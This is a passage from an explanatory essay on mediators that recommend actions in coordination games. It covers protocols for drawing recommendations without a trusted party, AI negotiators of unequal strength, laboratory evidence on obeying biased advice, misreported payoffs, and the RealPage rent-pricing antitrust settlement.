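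A driver who sent 1 or 2 waits on hearing "a" and goes on hearing "b". A driver who sent 3 or 4 does the opposite. Suppose driver 1 sent 1 and hears "a". Driver 2 must have sent 1, 2 or 3, and will wait if he sent 1 or 2 and go if he sent 3. Driver 1 therefore thinks driver 2 will wait with probability 2/3, as he would after a private recommendation to wait. Every row and every column of the table produces the target distribution, so neither driver can improve the odds by choosing a particular number.

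Lehrer and Sorin prove that such a table exists for every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, for any number of players. Their general method would need a 14-by-14 table for the crossing scheme that tells both drivers to wait 3/7 of the time. The method protects against one player who cheats but not against several who cheat together. They also point out that elections similarly combine private votes with a public result, so voters who act on both end up with correlated actions.

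Other protocols also remove the machine. Imre Bárány showed in 1992 that four or more players can produce the recommendations by exchanging messages among themselves. Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed in 2000 how two players can do it with cryptography, if neither has enough computing power to break the encryption. For the 3/7 scheme, one driver would write down seven pairs of recommendations, three in which both drivers wait, two in which only the first goes and two in which only the second goes, then shuffle and encrypt them. The other driver would pick a pair without being able to read it, and each driver would learn only their own recommendation.

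All of these methods start from a distribution the players have already agreed on. In Lehrer and Sorin's construction, the rules for interpreting the announcement are the same for every distribution, so the table alone determines who gets what. Even if A and B removed every trusted party from the draw, they could still disagree about how many entries in the table should say X.

### Representatives of unequal strength

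In practice, firms and people may leave these negotiations to AI representatives. Even perfectly loyal representatives would not be equally capable. A large company can pay for a stronger model and more thinking time than a person gets with a cheap subscription. Today both sides of a lawsuit rely on human minds, so a person sometimes outwits a much richer opponent. That becomes less likely if money buys better thinking. A company's many agents can also share information and work towards one goal, while the representatives of thousands of individuals would have to reconcile their clients' different aims.

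How much this matters is uncertain, because nobody has a good theory of how differences in ability change the agreements that negotiators reach. *CoopEval* offers indirect evidence. All its models played under the same rules, but with mediators GPT-4o obtained only 24 per cent of the cooperative gain, while Gemini with reasoning obtained 87 per cent. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best action and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable". This shows that a weak representative can lose much of its principal's potential gain through its own mistakes, but not that a strong one would win a dispute over the split, because the mediators left nothing to dispute.

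In the standards game, the danger of having a weaker representative depends on the procedure. For a coin toss, B's representative only has to name p = 0, which any model can do. To strike rules from a list, it has to put five numbers in order. Bargaining gives a stronger opponent more opportunities to gain an advantage. If B's representative lets A's side set B's disagreement payoff 1 too low, Nash's formula gives B 0.5 less, and in alternating offers a richer firm can also wait longer. A party that expects to have the weaker representative therefore has good reason to insist on a simple procedure.

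Individuals would still be better off with loyal representatives than if only companies and governments had them. But individuals would also need support from institutions, such as a public body that sets the procedure in advance or pays for a capable representative for anyone who can't afford one.

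## Whether people follow recommendations that favour the other side

The mediator can change what A and B get only if both follow its recommendations. The calculations so far are based on B adopting X whenever it expects A to, because 2 is more than 0. But a person in B's position might refuse, taking nothing to stop A from getting 10. If many people would do that, a designer that sets p close to 1 mostly produces mismatches, and a fair rule is also the practical one. If most people comply, any limit on the designer has to come from something other than refusals.

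Schelling described the white line down the centre of a road as a mediator, and thought it could be far to one side before the drivers with less room gained by ignoring it (quoted in Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018, *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*). Economists have since tested in the laboratory how far people follow recommendations that favour one side.

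### Why B might refuse

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike inequality. If player i earns $x_i$ and the other player earns $x_j$, then

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\,\max\{x_j - x_i,\,0\} - \beta\,\max\{x_i - x_j,\,0\}.$$

Here α measures how much player i minds being behind, and β, which is smaller, how much she minds being ahead.

If B hears X and expects A to adopt it, obeying gives B 2 and leaves it 8 behind A, so its utility is 2 − 8α. Adopting Y gives both firms 0, so B's utility is 0. B therefore refuses when α is above 1/4. Someone exactly at that threshold would pay up to 20 cents to take a dollar from a person who is ahead of her. The ratio is the same for B, because refusing takes 2 from B and 10 from A.

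When the mediator announces Y, A is behind by only 1, so A obeys unless α is above 3. Anbarcı and colleagues report Fehr and Schmidt's estimate that 40 per cent of people have an α above 1/2 and 10 per cent have one above 1. By those estimates, at least 40 per cent of people in B's position would refuse X, and at most 10 per cent in A's position would refuse Y.

Refusals on that scale would hurt B as well. If A always obeys and 40 per cent of B firms refuse, a mediator with p = 1 gives A an average of 6 and B an average of 1.2, which is less than B's 1.33 in the mixed equilibrium. A designer that earns a commission on A's sales would still choose X, since 6 is twice what A gets from Y. A designer that maximises total welfare would prefer X to a fully obeyed Y only if more than 7/12 of B firms (58 per cent) follow the recommendation.

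### Six games with growing inequality

Anbarcı and colleagues tested this account on 288 people at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. Each pair played a version of the Battle of the Sexes with a tough action and a soft one. If the two players chose differently, the tough one got M and the soft one got n. If they chose the same action, both got nothing. A computer recommended the tough action to one player and the soft action to the other, with equal chances for each. The device was therefore fair before the draw and favoured one player only after it.

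There were six pairs of values for M and n, and each subject played only one of the games. The table gives the results for the nine rounds in which everybody received a recommendation. The last two columns are calculated from the payoffs.

| M, n | Followed "soft" | Followed "tough" | Refuses "soft" if α is above | Trust needed to obey "soft" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7 | 84% | 92% | 2.33 | 59% |
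| 13, 7 | 79% | 87% | 1.17 | 65% |
| 10, 4 | 67% | 94% | 0.67 | 71% |
| 7, 1 | 58% | 91% | 0.17 | 88% |
| 10, 1 | 47% | 87% | 0.11 | 91% |
| 13, 1 | 41% | 92% | 0.08 | 93% |

Nearly everyone followed a recommendation to be tough. Obedience to "soft" fell from 84 to 41 per cent, in the order that the inequality thresholds predict. So people refuse advice that favours the other side more often when the gap between the two sides is wider or when they lose less by refusing.

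Even so, a recommendation worked better than a weaker cue. Anbarcı and colleagues compare their result with a 2008 experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, whose subjects had only the names of the actions to guide them. Those subjects usually matched when both matches paid each player 5, but their success nearly disappeared when each match paid one player 5.1 and the other 5.

In another nine rounds, one randomly chosen member of each pair decided whether the pair would receive recommendations. These deciders asked for them 78 per cent of the time, and no more often in the equal games than in the unequal ones. In the game with payoffs of 10 and 1, 76 per cent asked for them, but subjects then followed only half of the recommendations to be soft. Anbarcı and colleagues suggest that people don't foresee how much they will dislike an unfavourable draw. If so, B's consent to a mediator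 doesn't reliably predict whether B will obey it.

### Doubt about the other player

A player might also refuse because she doubts that the other player will obey, which has nothing to do with fairness. The last column of the table shows how much trust she needs. A player told to be soft gets n by obeying if the other player obeys, and M by being tough if the other doesn't. If she cares only about her own money, she should obey when she thinks the other will obey with a probability above M/(M + n). This trust threshold ranks the six games in the same order as the inequality threshold, so the order alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

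With payoffs of 10 and 1, players told to be soft were even right to doubt that their opponents would follow recommendations. Only 87 per cent of subjects followed a recommendation to be tough, so a player told to be soft earned 0.87 on average by obeying and would have earned 1.30 by refusing. But in the rounds with voluntary recommendations, 98 per cent followed "tough" in this game, so a player told to be soft could expect about 0.98 from obeying and 0.18 from refusing. Half of the players told to be soft still refused, either because they badly misjudged their opponents or because they minded the inequality.

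Cason and Sharma (2007), in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, had already tried to separate the two motives. Their subjects played a game like Chicken. If both yielded, each got 39, and if both fought, each got 3. If only one fought, that player got 48 and the other got 9. The mediator gave its recommendations privately. A quarter of the time it told both to yield, and otherwise it told one player, chosen with equal probability, to fight and the other to yield. If both obeyed, each would earn 31.125 on average, compared with 28.5 from taking turns at fighting. Subjects followed about 80 per cent of the recommendations, according to Duffy and Feltovich, but were reluctant to follow some.

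A subject told to yield has a 60 per cent chance of facing someone told to fight. If the other player is certain to obey, she expects 21 whether she yields or fights. If she thinks there is any chance he will disobey, and that he is equally likely to ignore either recommendation, she expects more from fighting.

Cason and Sharma therefore had subjects play against robots that always obeyed, and the subjects played the recommended equilibrium. In a control treatment, another person received the robot's earnings, so a subject who disliked falling behind somebody had the same reason to disobey as against a human opponent. People followed the recommendations there too. This is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Schmidt's function, under which anyone with a positive α should have fought, because yielding leaves a player 39 behind in three cases out of five. Cason and Sharma conclude that players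 who disobeyed were unsure what the others would do.

Duffy and Feltovich found that people also judge whether a mediator's advice is good. They gave each of 192 subjects in Pittsburgh one of four devices for the game of Chicken at the crossing. Each subject played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. The last column shows how often subjects would have matched the recommendations if they had ignored them and played the mixed Nash equilibrium.

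| Device | Each expects if both obey | Equilibrium? | Followed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait a third of the time | 6.33 | Yes | 73% | 53% |
| Traffic light | 6 | Yes | 67% | 50% |
| Both go a fifth of the time | 4.8 | Yes | 54% | 48% |
| Both wait four fifths of the time | 6.8 | No | 60% | 58% |

Subjects largely ignored the device that recommended collisions, although obeying it was an equilibrium. A and B would probably also ignore a seller of converters who tried to keep them in the mixed equilibrium. Subjects gained less from good recommendations than the theory predicts. They earned 5.44 on average with the best device, 5.65 with the traffic light and 5.39 with no recommendations, and the differences between the devices aren't statistically significant.

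All four devices treat the two drivers alike, so they don't show how people respond to a biased mediator. However, with the traffic light, subjects followed 78 per cent of the recommendations to wait and 57 per cent of those to go. Here people preferred waiting, which guarantees at least 3, to going, which may give nothing, even when waiting left them with less than the other driver.

### Accepting or refusing the whole device

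In these experiments, people heard their recommendation before deciding what to do. In *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020) instead asked players to accept or refuse the device before it drew an outcome. Those who accepted had to take the action it drew for them, as in the coarse correlated equilibria described earlier.

The experiment involved 264 people at Lancaster University, in seven treatments. The main game had three actions per player and one Nash equilibrium, which paid each player £3. The device chose between payoffs of (3, 3), (5, 2) and (2, 5) with equal probability, so each player's expected payoff was £3.33. If the other player accepted, a player who refused could expect at most £2.67.

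In the main treatment, 48 subjects made this choice for 20 rounds. Both players accepted in 6.5 per cent of pairs, and neither accepted in 63.5 per cent. Neither keeping the same partners throughout nor changing the payoffs made a real difference.

Georgalos and colleagues ran treatments that count against one explanation they consider, that subjects disliked the two unequal outcomes. When people could choose between a sure £3 and a lottery over £2, £3 and £5, they chose the lottery. The result was very similar when a subject chose for a pair, between £3 each and a lottery over the same three splits as in the game. So people accepted both the risk and the inequality when nothing depended on what the other person did.

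In the game, a player who accepts while the other refuses expects £1.67 instead of the £3 she could have had. She should therefore accept only if she thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to accept. Refusing is the risk-dominant choice, meaning that it pays more if the other player is equally likely to accept or refuse.

The acceptance rate is probably a poor guide to the standards game, because subjects who refused could still settle on an equilibrium that was easy to find and gave both players £3. The firms would fall back on the mixed equilibrium, so they have much more to lose by doing without a mediator. We can't learn much about B from the delegation rates in *CoopEval* either, because its mediators always split the gains equally.

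### A device that is biased before the draw

Every device described so far in this section gives both players the same expected payoff. A designer that sets p = 0.62 gives A an expected payoff of 7.32 and B only 2.77. Someone might accept losing a fair draw but object to a draw weighted toward the other player.

The economist Kota Saito extended Fehr and Schmidt's function in 2013 to allow for both objections:

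$$V_i = \delta\,U_i\bigl(E[x_i],\,E[x_j]\bigr) + (1-\delta)\,E\bigl[U_i(x_i,\,x_j)\bigr].$$

The first term applies the dislike of inequality to expected payoffs, before the draw, and the second applies it to actual payoffs, after the draw. The weight δ sets how much the first term matters.

In the standards game, B's expected payoff before the draw is 9p − 1 lower than A's. At p = 1/9, the maximin choice, the expected payoffs are equal, but B still gets 8 less than A whenever the mediator announces X. At p = 1, the mediator always announces X, so the gap is 8 both before and after the draw.

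Once B has heard X, only the actual payoffs are left to compare, so the threshold of 1/4 is the same whatever p was. The bias matters when B decides whether to accept the mediator at all. Suppose that B cares only about inequality before the draw (δ = 1), and that the firms would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, in which B is 0.97 behind. Then B accepts if

$$4 - 2p - \alpha\,(9p - 1) \;\ge\; 1.33 - 0.97\,\alpha.$$

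At p = 1, B refuses if its α, which measures how much it minds being behind, is above roughly 0.1. The threshold rises to 0.40 at p = 0.62 and 0.66 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.22, which is the equal-gains rule, B accepts whatever its α, because the mediator leaves the gap between the firms unchanged. If people in B's position have these preferences, the equal-gains rule gives A as much as it can get without any risk of refusal.

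Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, tested how people respond to biased recommendations. They had 216 people in Munich play a Volunteer's Dilemma in pairs. Both players get 10 if at least one volunteers and nothing otherwise, and volunteering costs 5. A third of the subjects played without recommendations. For another third, a device told one player to volunteer and the other not to, with equal chances. For the rest, it told the same player to volunteer 90 per cent of the time. Subjects knew the odds, saw both recommendations, and kept their roles for 30 rounds. If everybody followed the biased device, the favoured players would average 9.5 and the others 5.5.

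| | No device | 50/50 device | 90/10 device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 79% | 75% |
| Pairs with exactly one volunteer | 45% | 66% | 62% |
| Average earnings | 5.31 | 6.17 | 5.99 |

The two devices did about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. The disadvantaged players followed their recommendations more often than the favoured players did, although they were more likely to say in a questionnaire afterwards that they felt disadvantaged. On this evidence, a designer could heavily favour one side and still have both sides follow the recommendations.

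However, only the favoured players gained. They earned 7.00 on average, while disadvantaged players earned 4.98, about what they would have earned in the mixed equilibrium without a device. Much of the shortfall came from the favoured side. Only 61 per cent of favoured players expected most of the others to follow the recommendations, compared with 75 per cent of players in the same role under the fair device. Those who did not expect this followed their own recommendations only 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise they volunteered in case the disadvantaged players refused to, which seldom happened.

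In the standards game, A would have less reason to hedge like this. When the mediator recommends X, A does better to adopt it as long as it thinks B's chance of doing the same is above 3/13, or about 23 per cent. But B is less protected than the disadvantaged players in Munich, who could guarantee themselves 5 by volunteering. B gets nothing if it adopts X and A doesn't.

Kurz and colleagues name other features of their design that may have made people more likely to comply. Subjects had no fair device available, and Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels found in a 2005 experiment that people accept a biased procedure more readily when an unbiased one isn't feasible. The experimenters had chosen the odds and assigned the roles at random. People might refuse more often if another player had set the odds, just as they refuse unfair offers more often when one person imposes them than when a group decides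 on them. Subjects also didn't see any results until the end, so they couldn't watch the other side pull ahead.

An AI company that sets p differs on nearly all of these points. It could have chosen another p, everyone can know this, and its clients see the results. An older experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues (1992) also suggests the opposite of the Munich result. According to Kurz and colleagues' summary, subjects were more likely to follow public announcements that gave both players equal average payoffs over a session than announcements that didn't.

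### An experiment that would settle it

The standards game would be a good test of the two explanations, resentment and lack of trust, because each applies most strongly to a different player. In Anbarcı and colleagues' symmetric games, the player with most reason to resent a recommendation also needs the most trust to obey it. In the standards game, B falls 8 behind when it obeys X, but needs to be only 67 per cent sure that A will obey, since B's own favourite outcome gives it just 4. A falls only 1 behind when it obeys Y, but needs to be 77 per cent sure that B will obey, because A would be giving up a chance of 10.

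The compliance rates in the Istanbul games with the nearest thresholds give a rough forecast.

| | B obeys X | A obeys Y |
|---|---|---|
| If people refuse because of inequality | about 60% | over 84% |
| If people refuse because of doubt | about 75% | about 64% |

B refuses more often than A if inequality is the reason for refusing, and less often if doubt is the reason. The forecast assumes that students in other countries, playing for different stakes, would behave like those in Istanbul, so which player refuses more often matters more than the exact rates.

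That part of the experiment would need only one device. The experimenter would assign pairs to different values of p, say 0.11, 0.55 and 1, and compare how often B obeys the same announcement of X, to learn whether bias before the draw matters. Some pairs should be told that a fairer p was available and that A picked the one in use, and others that both players voted for the one in use. Subjects should also estimate, for money, how likely the other player is to obey, and some should play against robots whose earnings go to a real person, as in Cason and Sharma's control treatment.

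Experiments should also vary the source of the advice. In the Istanbul experiment, subjects saw "the computer suggests that you play" followed by an action, and they knew that a lottery had picked it. An AI adviser that gives reasons for recommending X could get more compliance than a lottery, or less if B suspects that the adviser is working for A.

If B obeyed X as often at p = 1 as at p = 0.11, even when A had picked the device, B's refusals would not limit how far a designer could tilt it towards A. If B's obedience fell steeply as p rose, a designer that wanted the firms to match would have to lower p in B's favour, even if it did not care about fairness. There would then be a practical reason for a fair rule as well as a principled one.

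## What every rule needs to know: the parties' payoffs and whose interests count

Even if A and B agree on a rule and obey every recommendation, the mediator can't apply the rule without a list of the parties and each party's payoff at each outcome. The payoffs usually come from the parties themselves, who have reasons to misstate them. The list usually includes only those who signed up, leaving out everyone else the outcome affects. An error in either input can make a fair rule produce an unfair p.

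### Overstating and understating payoffs

Suppose the mediator knows A's payoffs but accepts whatever payoffs B reports for itself. B's true payoffs are 2 from matching on X and 4 from matching on Y, but B multiplies both by the same factor before reporting them.

| B reports for X and Y | p under the welfare rule | B really expects | p under maximin | B really expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
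| 2 and 4 (true) | 1 | 2 | 0.11 | 3.78 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 3.09 |
| 8 and 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.87 | 2.27 |

B gains by exaggerating its payoffs under the welfare rule and by understating them under maximin. Under the welfare rule, exaggeration has no effect until B multiplies its payoffs by more than 3.5, when p drops from 1 to 0. B's true payoff then doubles, A loses 7, and the true total falls from 12 to 7, the lowest of any efficient outcome. Under maximin, B gets its favourite outcome by reporting three quarters of its true payoffs or less.

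A can lie too. If A claims a fifth of its true payoffs and B is honest, maximin sets p at 1. If neither firm can get away with claiming less than, say, a tenth of its true payoffs, both will claim a tenth, the lies will cancel, and p will return to 0.11. The lies don't cancel if one firm can hide more than the other, so a listed company that publishes its accounts would lose out to a private one that doesn't.

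### Misreporting under Nash bargaining

B gains nothing under Nash's rule by multiplying all its payoffs by the same factor, because the rule ignores units. To gain, B has to misstate how its payoffs compare with each other. If it reports that X is worth 1 and Y is still worth 4, Nash's rule lowers p from 0.62 to 0.48, and B's true expected payoff rises from 2.77 to 3.03. The disagreement point in this calculation is the payoff each firm can guarantee itself, so B's lie shifts that point as well.

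*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) works out the classic case, in which two people divide a single good, such as a sum of money. Each person reports a utility function, which must be concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. The more sharply the function bends, the more that person dislikes risk.

Nash's rule gives less to a person who dislikes risk. Suppose two players split a dollar, and one player's utility equals her money while the other's equals the square root of his. At an even split, an extra cent raises her utility by 2 per cent and his by 1 per cent, so moving money to her increases the product of their utilities. The product is highest when she gets two thirds of the dollar. If he claimed that his utility also equalled his money, he would get half.

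A straight line is each player's best report whatever the other reports, because it is the least concave function a player can report. Both players therefore claim to be indifferent to risk, and the rule splits the money equally whatever their true preferences.

The result is similar in the standards game if the firms' profits are public and only their attitudes to risk are private. If B admitted that it valued a sure 2 as much as a 62.5 per cent chance of 4, p would rise to 0.77. Both firms do best by claiming to be indifferent to risk, which gives the earlier p of 0.62. So public accounts would leave little room to exploit Nash's rule, which B could do with private accounts by claiming that X is worth 1.

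### Mediators that make lying nearly useless

If nobody can check players' reports, a designer can try to make lying unprofitable. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, study a mediator that asks each player for her type, the private information that determines her payoffs, then suggests an action to her. The mediator can't make payments or enforce its advice, players may opt out, and it doesn't know which types are likely.

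The obvious design, which computes an equilibrium from the reports and recommends it, can fail even when only one party lies, because that party's false report may switch the mediator to an equilibrium the liar prefers. B's exaggeration did this under the welfare rule once the factor passed 3.5.

Kearns and colleagues instead add random noise, so that no player's report has much effect on what the others hear. If τ is the list of reported types and M is the mediator, they require

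$$\Pr\bigl[M(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})_{-i}\in S\bigr]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr\bigl[M(\tau_i',\tau_{-i})_{-i}\in S\bigr]+\delta$$

for every player $i$, every pair of reports $\tau_i$ and $\tau_i'$ that she might make, and every set $S$ of recommendations to the other players. With small ε and δ, the others hear almost the same thing whichever report she makes. Her own recommendation can depend on her report as much as it likes. They call the condition joint differential privacy.

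The mediator simulates the players learning the game over many rounds. Each simulated player shifts towards actions that have done well, but sees only noisy scores. The average of their play comes close to a correlated equilibrium.

A player who lies or disobeys can then gain at most

$$\eta + U(\varepsilon+\delta+\beta),$$

where η is how far the recommendations fall short of an exact equilibrium, U is the largest possible payoff and β is the probability that the computation fails. The reason is that her lie barely changes what the others do, and her honest recommendation was already close to the best reply to that. More noise lowers ε but raises η, so the designer has to balance them.

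The guarantee holds only in large games, where one player's action has little effect on any other player's payoff. The standards game is as far from this as possible, since B's action can cut A's payoff from 10 to 0. The guarantee would hold better in a market where thousands of A and B firms meet at random.

In general, the mediator must also be able to verify participants' types. Kearns and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Player 1 doesn't care where he goes, and the mediator sends him to the beach or the mountain at random. Player 2 gets ½ for going to the beach. She also gets 1 for being where player 1 is if she is sociable, or for being where he isn't if she is antisocial. The mediator sends a sociable player 2 to the beach and an antisocial one wherever player 1 isn't. A sociable player 2 who reports her type honestly has an expected payoff of 1. If she claims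 to be antisocial and then goes to the place the mediator didn't recommend, she always finds player 1, and her expected payoff is 5/4.

Verification is realistic in some settings. Kearns and colleagues mention financial markets, where a firm may face legal penalties for misstating facts about itself, and organ matching, where a mediator can test blood types. They also show that the mediator does not need verification in congestion games, such as choosing routes through traffic, where each driver's travel time depends only on how many others use the same roads. The mediator simulates drivers switching to faster routes and shows the simulated drivers only noisy counts of the cars on each road.

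The error shrinks roughly as one over the fourth root of the number of players, so halving it takes about sixteen times as many players. For a million players with two actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, the formula for general games gives a possible gain from misbehaving of about 0.17, omitting some constants. This is an upper bound, and the actual gain may be much smaller.

The guarantee also applies only when a player lies alone. Suppose a mediator sets one p for 1,000 pairs by applying Nash's rule to the average report on each side. A single B firm that reports 1 instead of 2 for X gains about 0.0004. If all 1,000 B firms do so, each gains 0.27. A trade association could organise this, or an AI system that advised all the B firms on what to report.

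The most serious limit on choosing p, which Kearns and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that the designer doesn't control which approximate equilibrium their mediator reaches. Giving up this control is part of how the designer gets honest reports, even though the reports were meant to inform that choice. In certain classes of games, every approximate equilibrium has a fairly high total payoff, so the designer loses little of the total, but this doesn't settle how the players divide it.

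### Learning payoffs from obedience

A mediator could also watch what the parties do instead of asking about their payoffs. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) models a mediator that knows which actions each player has but none of the payoffs. In every round it announces a distribution, sends private recommendations and sees whether each player follows them.

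In the standards game, the mediator can tell B to adopt X while varying the probability that A has also been told X. B obeys when that probability is above 2/3 and adopts Y when it is below. The mediator can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and so learn that B gains twice as much from matching A on Y as on X.

Alanqary and colleagues prove that a mediator can learn this kind of information for almost any game in which no action is always at least as good as another. The players must sometimes choose improvements that aren't the best available, because such choices show how they rank their other options. If they always choose their best action, the mediator can't tell some games apart. The number of recommendations the mediator may need grows exponentially as the players approach perfect rationality.

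The number of distributions it has to try grows in proportion to nmM log(1/ε), for n players with up to m actions each, M joint actions and an error of ε. This number rises only slowly as ε shrinks, but M grows as fast with the number of players as the welfare rule's linear programme did.

They also give a method that makes good recommendations while it learns. It guesses the payoffs and recommends a correlated equilibrium of the guessed game. When a player disobeys, it discards every guess inconsistent with the disobedience and picks a new one near the middle of those that remain. Over T rounds, the players' total incentive to disobey grows only as nM log T. The method works with any correlated equilibrium of the guessed game, so it doesn't address which one to choose.

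It could not do so, because a mediator can't learn everything the selection rules require from whether players obey. It can learn a player's payoffs only up to two kinds of change that leave her behaviour the same. One multiplies all her payoffs by a positive number, which is how B lied in the table above. The other adds an amount that depends only on what the other players do. The two versions of B below obey and disobey in exactly the same cases.

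| | First B gets | Second B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt X | 2 | 7 |
| A adopts X, B adopts Y | 0 | 5 |
| Both adopt Y | 4 | 4 |
| A adopts Y, B adopts X | 0 | 0 |

The second B might sell a component that goes into every X product, so it earns 5 whenever A adopts X. Like A, it prefers to match on X, so every rule that picks an efficient outcome sets p at 1. For the first B, the same rules set p anywhere from 0.11 to 1. The mediator can't learn which equilibrium B prefers by watching B.

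B can also deceive a mediator that learns. Alanqary and colleagues assume that players respond to each recommendation without trying to influence later ones. Suppose the designer fills in the missing information by assuming that a mismatch has a payoff of zero, and then applies Nash's rule. B could act as if X were worth only 1 by refusing X unless A is at least 80 per cent likely to adopt it. B would lose at most 0.8 in a test round, and would recover that within a few rounds if p were 0.48 instead of 0.62.

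Players can also mislead the mediator by disobeying when they aren't trying to deceive it. The method assumes that players trust each other to obey, but many subjects in the laboratory experiments probably didn't, so a mediator would have mistaken some of their doubt for dislike of the recommended action.

### A fair deal between landlords

The list of parties can be wrong even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose two landlords each choose a high or a low rent. Their payoffs are those of Tennenholtz's Prisoner's Dilemma, where charging a high rent counts as cooperating. This example adds a payoff for the tenants.

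| | Landlord 1 | Landlord 2 | Tenants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rents low | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Only landlord 1's rent high | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Only landlord 2's rent high | 6 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Both rents high | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Without a mediator, both landlords keep rents low. A delegation mediator can raise both rents and give each landlord 4. If the landlords are the only parties, the welfare rule, maximin and all the bargaining rules favor this outcome. It is efficient and equal between the landlords, and both consented to it. But the landlords are acting as a cartel, and the tenants lose 7.

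### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords across the United States daily rent recommendations (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and in January 2025 accused RealPage and six landlords of violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the federal ban on agreements that restrain trade (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al.*, 2025).

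RealPage's software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, and prosecutors said it let landlords compete less and raise rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the software also had features to limit rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where rival managers shared sensitive information. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

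The department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), it stops RealPage from using competitively sensitive information to set rents and ends practices that aligned prices among competing landlords. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage agreed without a trial, and the judgment is no admission of wrongdoing. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* lists some of the terms:

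- The software can't use competitors' non-public data when it prices an apartment.
- Some of the data that trains its models must be at least a year old.
- Landlords have to switch on automatic acceptance of its recommendations themselves.

The last term matters for the theory because a landlord who accepts every price automatically has come close to delegating. In a one-off game like the one above, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma, recommendations alone can't raise rents. But landlords who compete month after month can sustain high rents even without delegating, so the theory doesn't show that recommendations alone are harmless.

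A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The U.S. Department of Justice has since reached terms with the landlord Willow Bridge. Its proposed judgment in that case, filed on 6 July, refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

The federal judgment doesn't end the whole dispute. Nine states filed a consent judgment with another landlord, LivCor, in June. A group of states has since urged the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes their claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In a separate Tennessee case, renters accused dozens of landlords of fixing rents through the software. The judge in that case gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, Monterose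 (2026) reported in October in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*.

No court has decided in the federal case against RealPage whether the software was an illegal cartel. The case is good evidence of how a government reacts when competing firms share an adviser, but weaker evidence of how much such an adviser raises prices.

### Three ways to protect outsiders

If the welfare rule counts the tenants' payoffs, it keeps both rents low, because the total is then 12 instead of 11. In the standards game, the rule would switch from X to Y if customers gained more than 5 from having Y. But the landlords would choose low rents without a mediator, so they would have no reason to pay for one that counted tenants.

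Other rules protect outsiders less reliably. If maximin treats all the tenants as one party, the best plan keeps both rents high 90 per cent of the time, which gives each landlord 3.7 and the tenants 3.7 in total. If it treats them as 100 people who share the tenants' payoff equally, each tenant is worse off than either landlord, so rents stay low. The designer would have to decide how many parties the tenants count as, and would also need their payoffs, which the tenants never reported and the landlords have an incentive to understate.

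The RealPage settlement forbids some mediation, mainly by restricting the data RealPage can use. Critics think the restriction is too narrow. In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms would stop RealPage from setting common pricing rules, and why it could still use some data from competitors. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

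The theory partly supports the critics. Rivals who apply the same pricing rule to public data can still move their prices together. A ban on sharing data would also have to cover landlords' records of which recommendations they accepted, since a mediator can learn a lot about payoffs from them. A ban on all advice to competitors would be too broad, because it would also cover the mediator that helps A and B to match, and customers may want the two firms' products to work together as much as the firms do.

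The Tunney Act already gives outsiders a say in American antitrust settlements by allowing the public 60 days to comment before a judge decides. The institute's questions about RealPage came through that process. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the government told the court that the settlement fully resolved the problem, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement. The judge approved the settlement later that month.

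A right to comment leaves the decision with someone else. Renters got more by suing the landlords, but the money came years after they had signed their leases, and it gives them no say in how the software sets the next rent. A veto would give them control. In the landlords' game, they would veto every plan that ever raised a rent, because they get 10 when both rents are low and at most 5 otherwise. Blocking all those plans is appropriate when the landlords are a cartel. But in the standards game, a veto for customers who prefer Y could force A to give up 7 for a small benefit to them, and the designer would still have to decide which customers get a veto.
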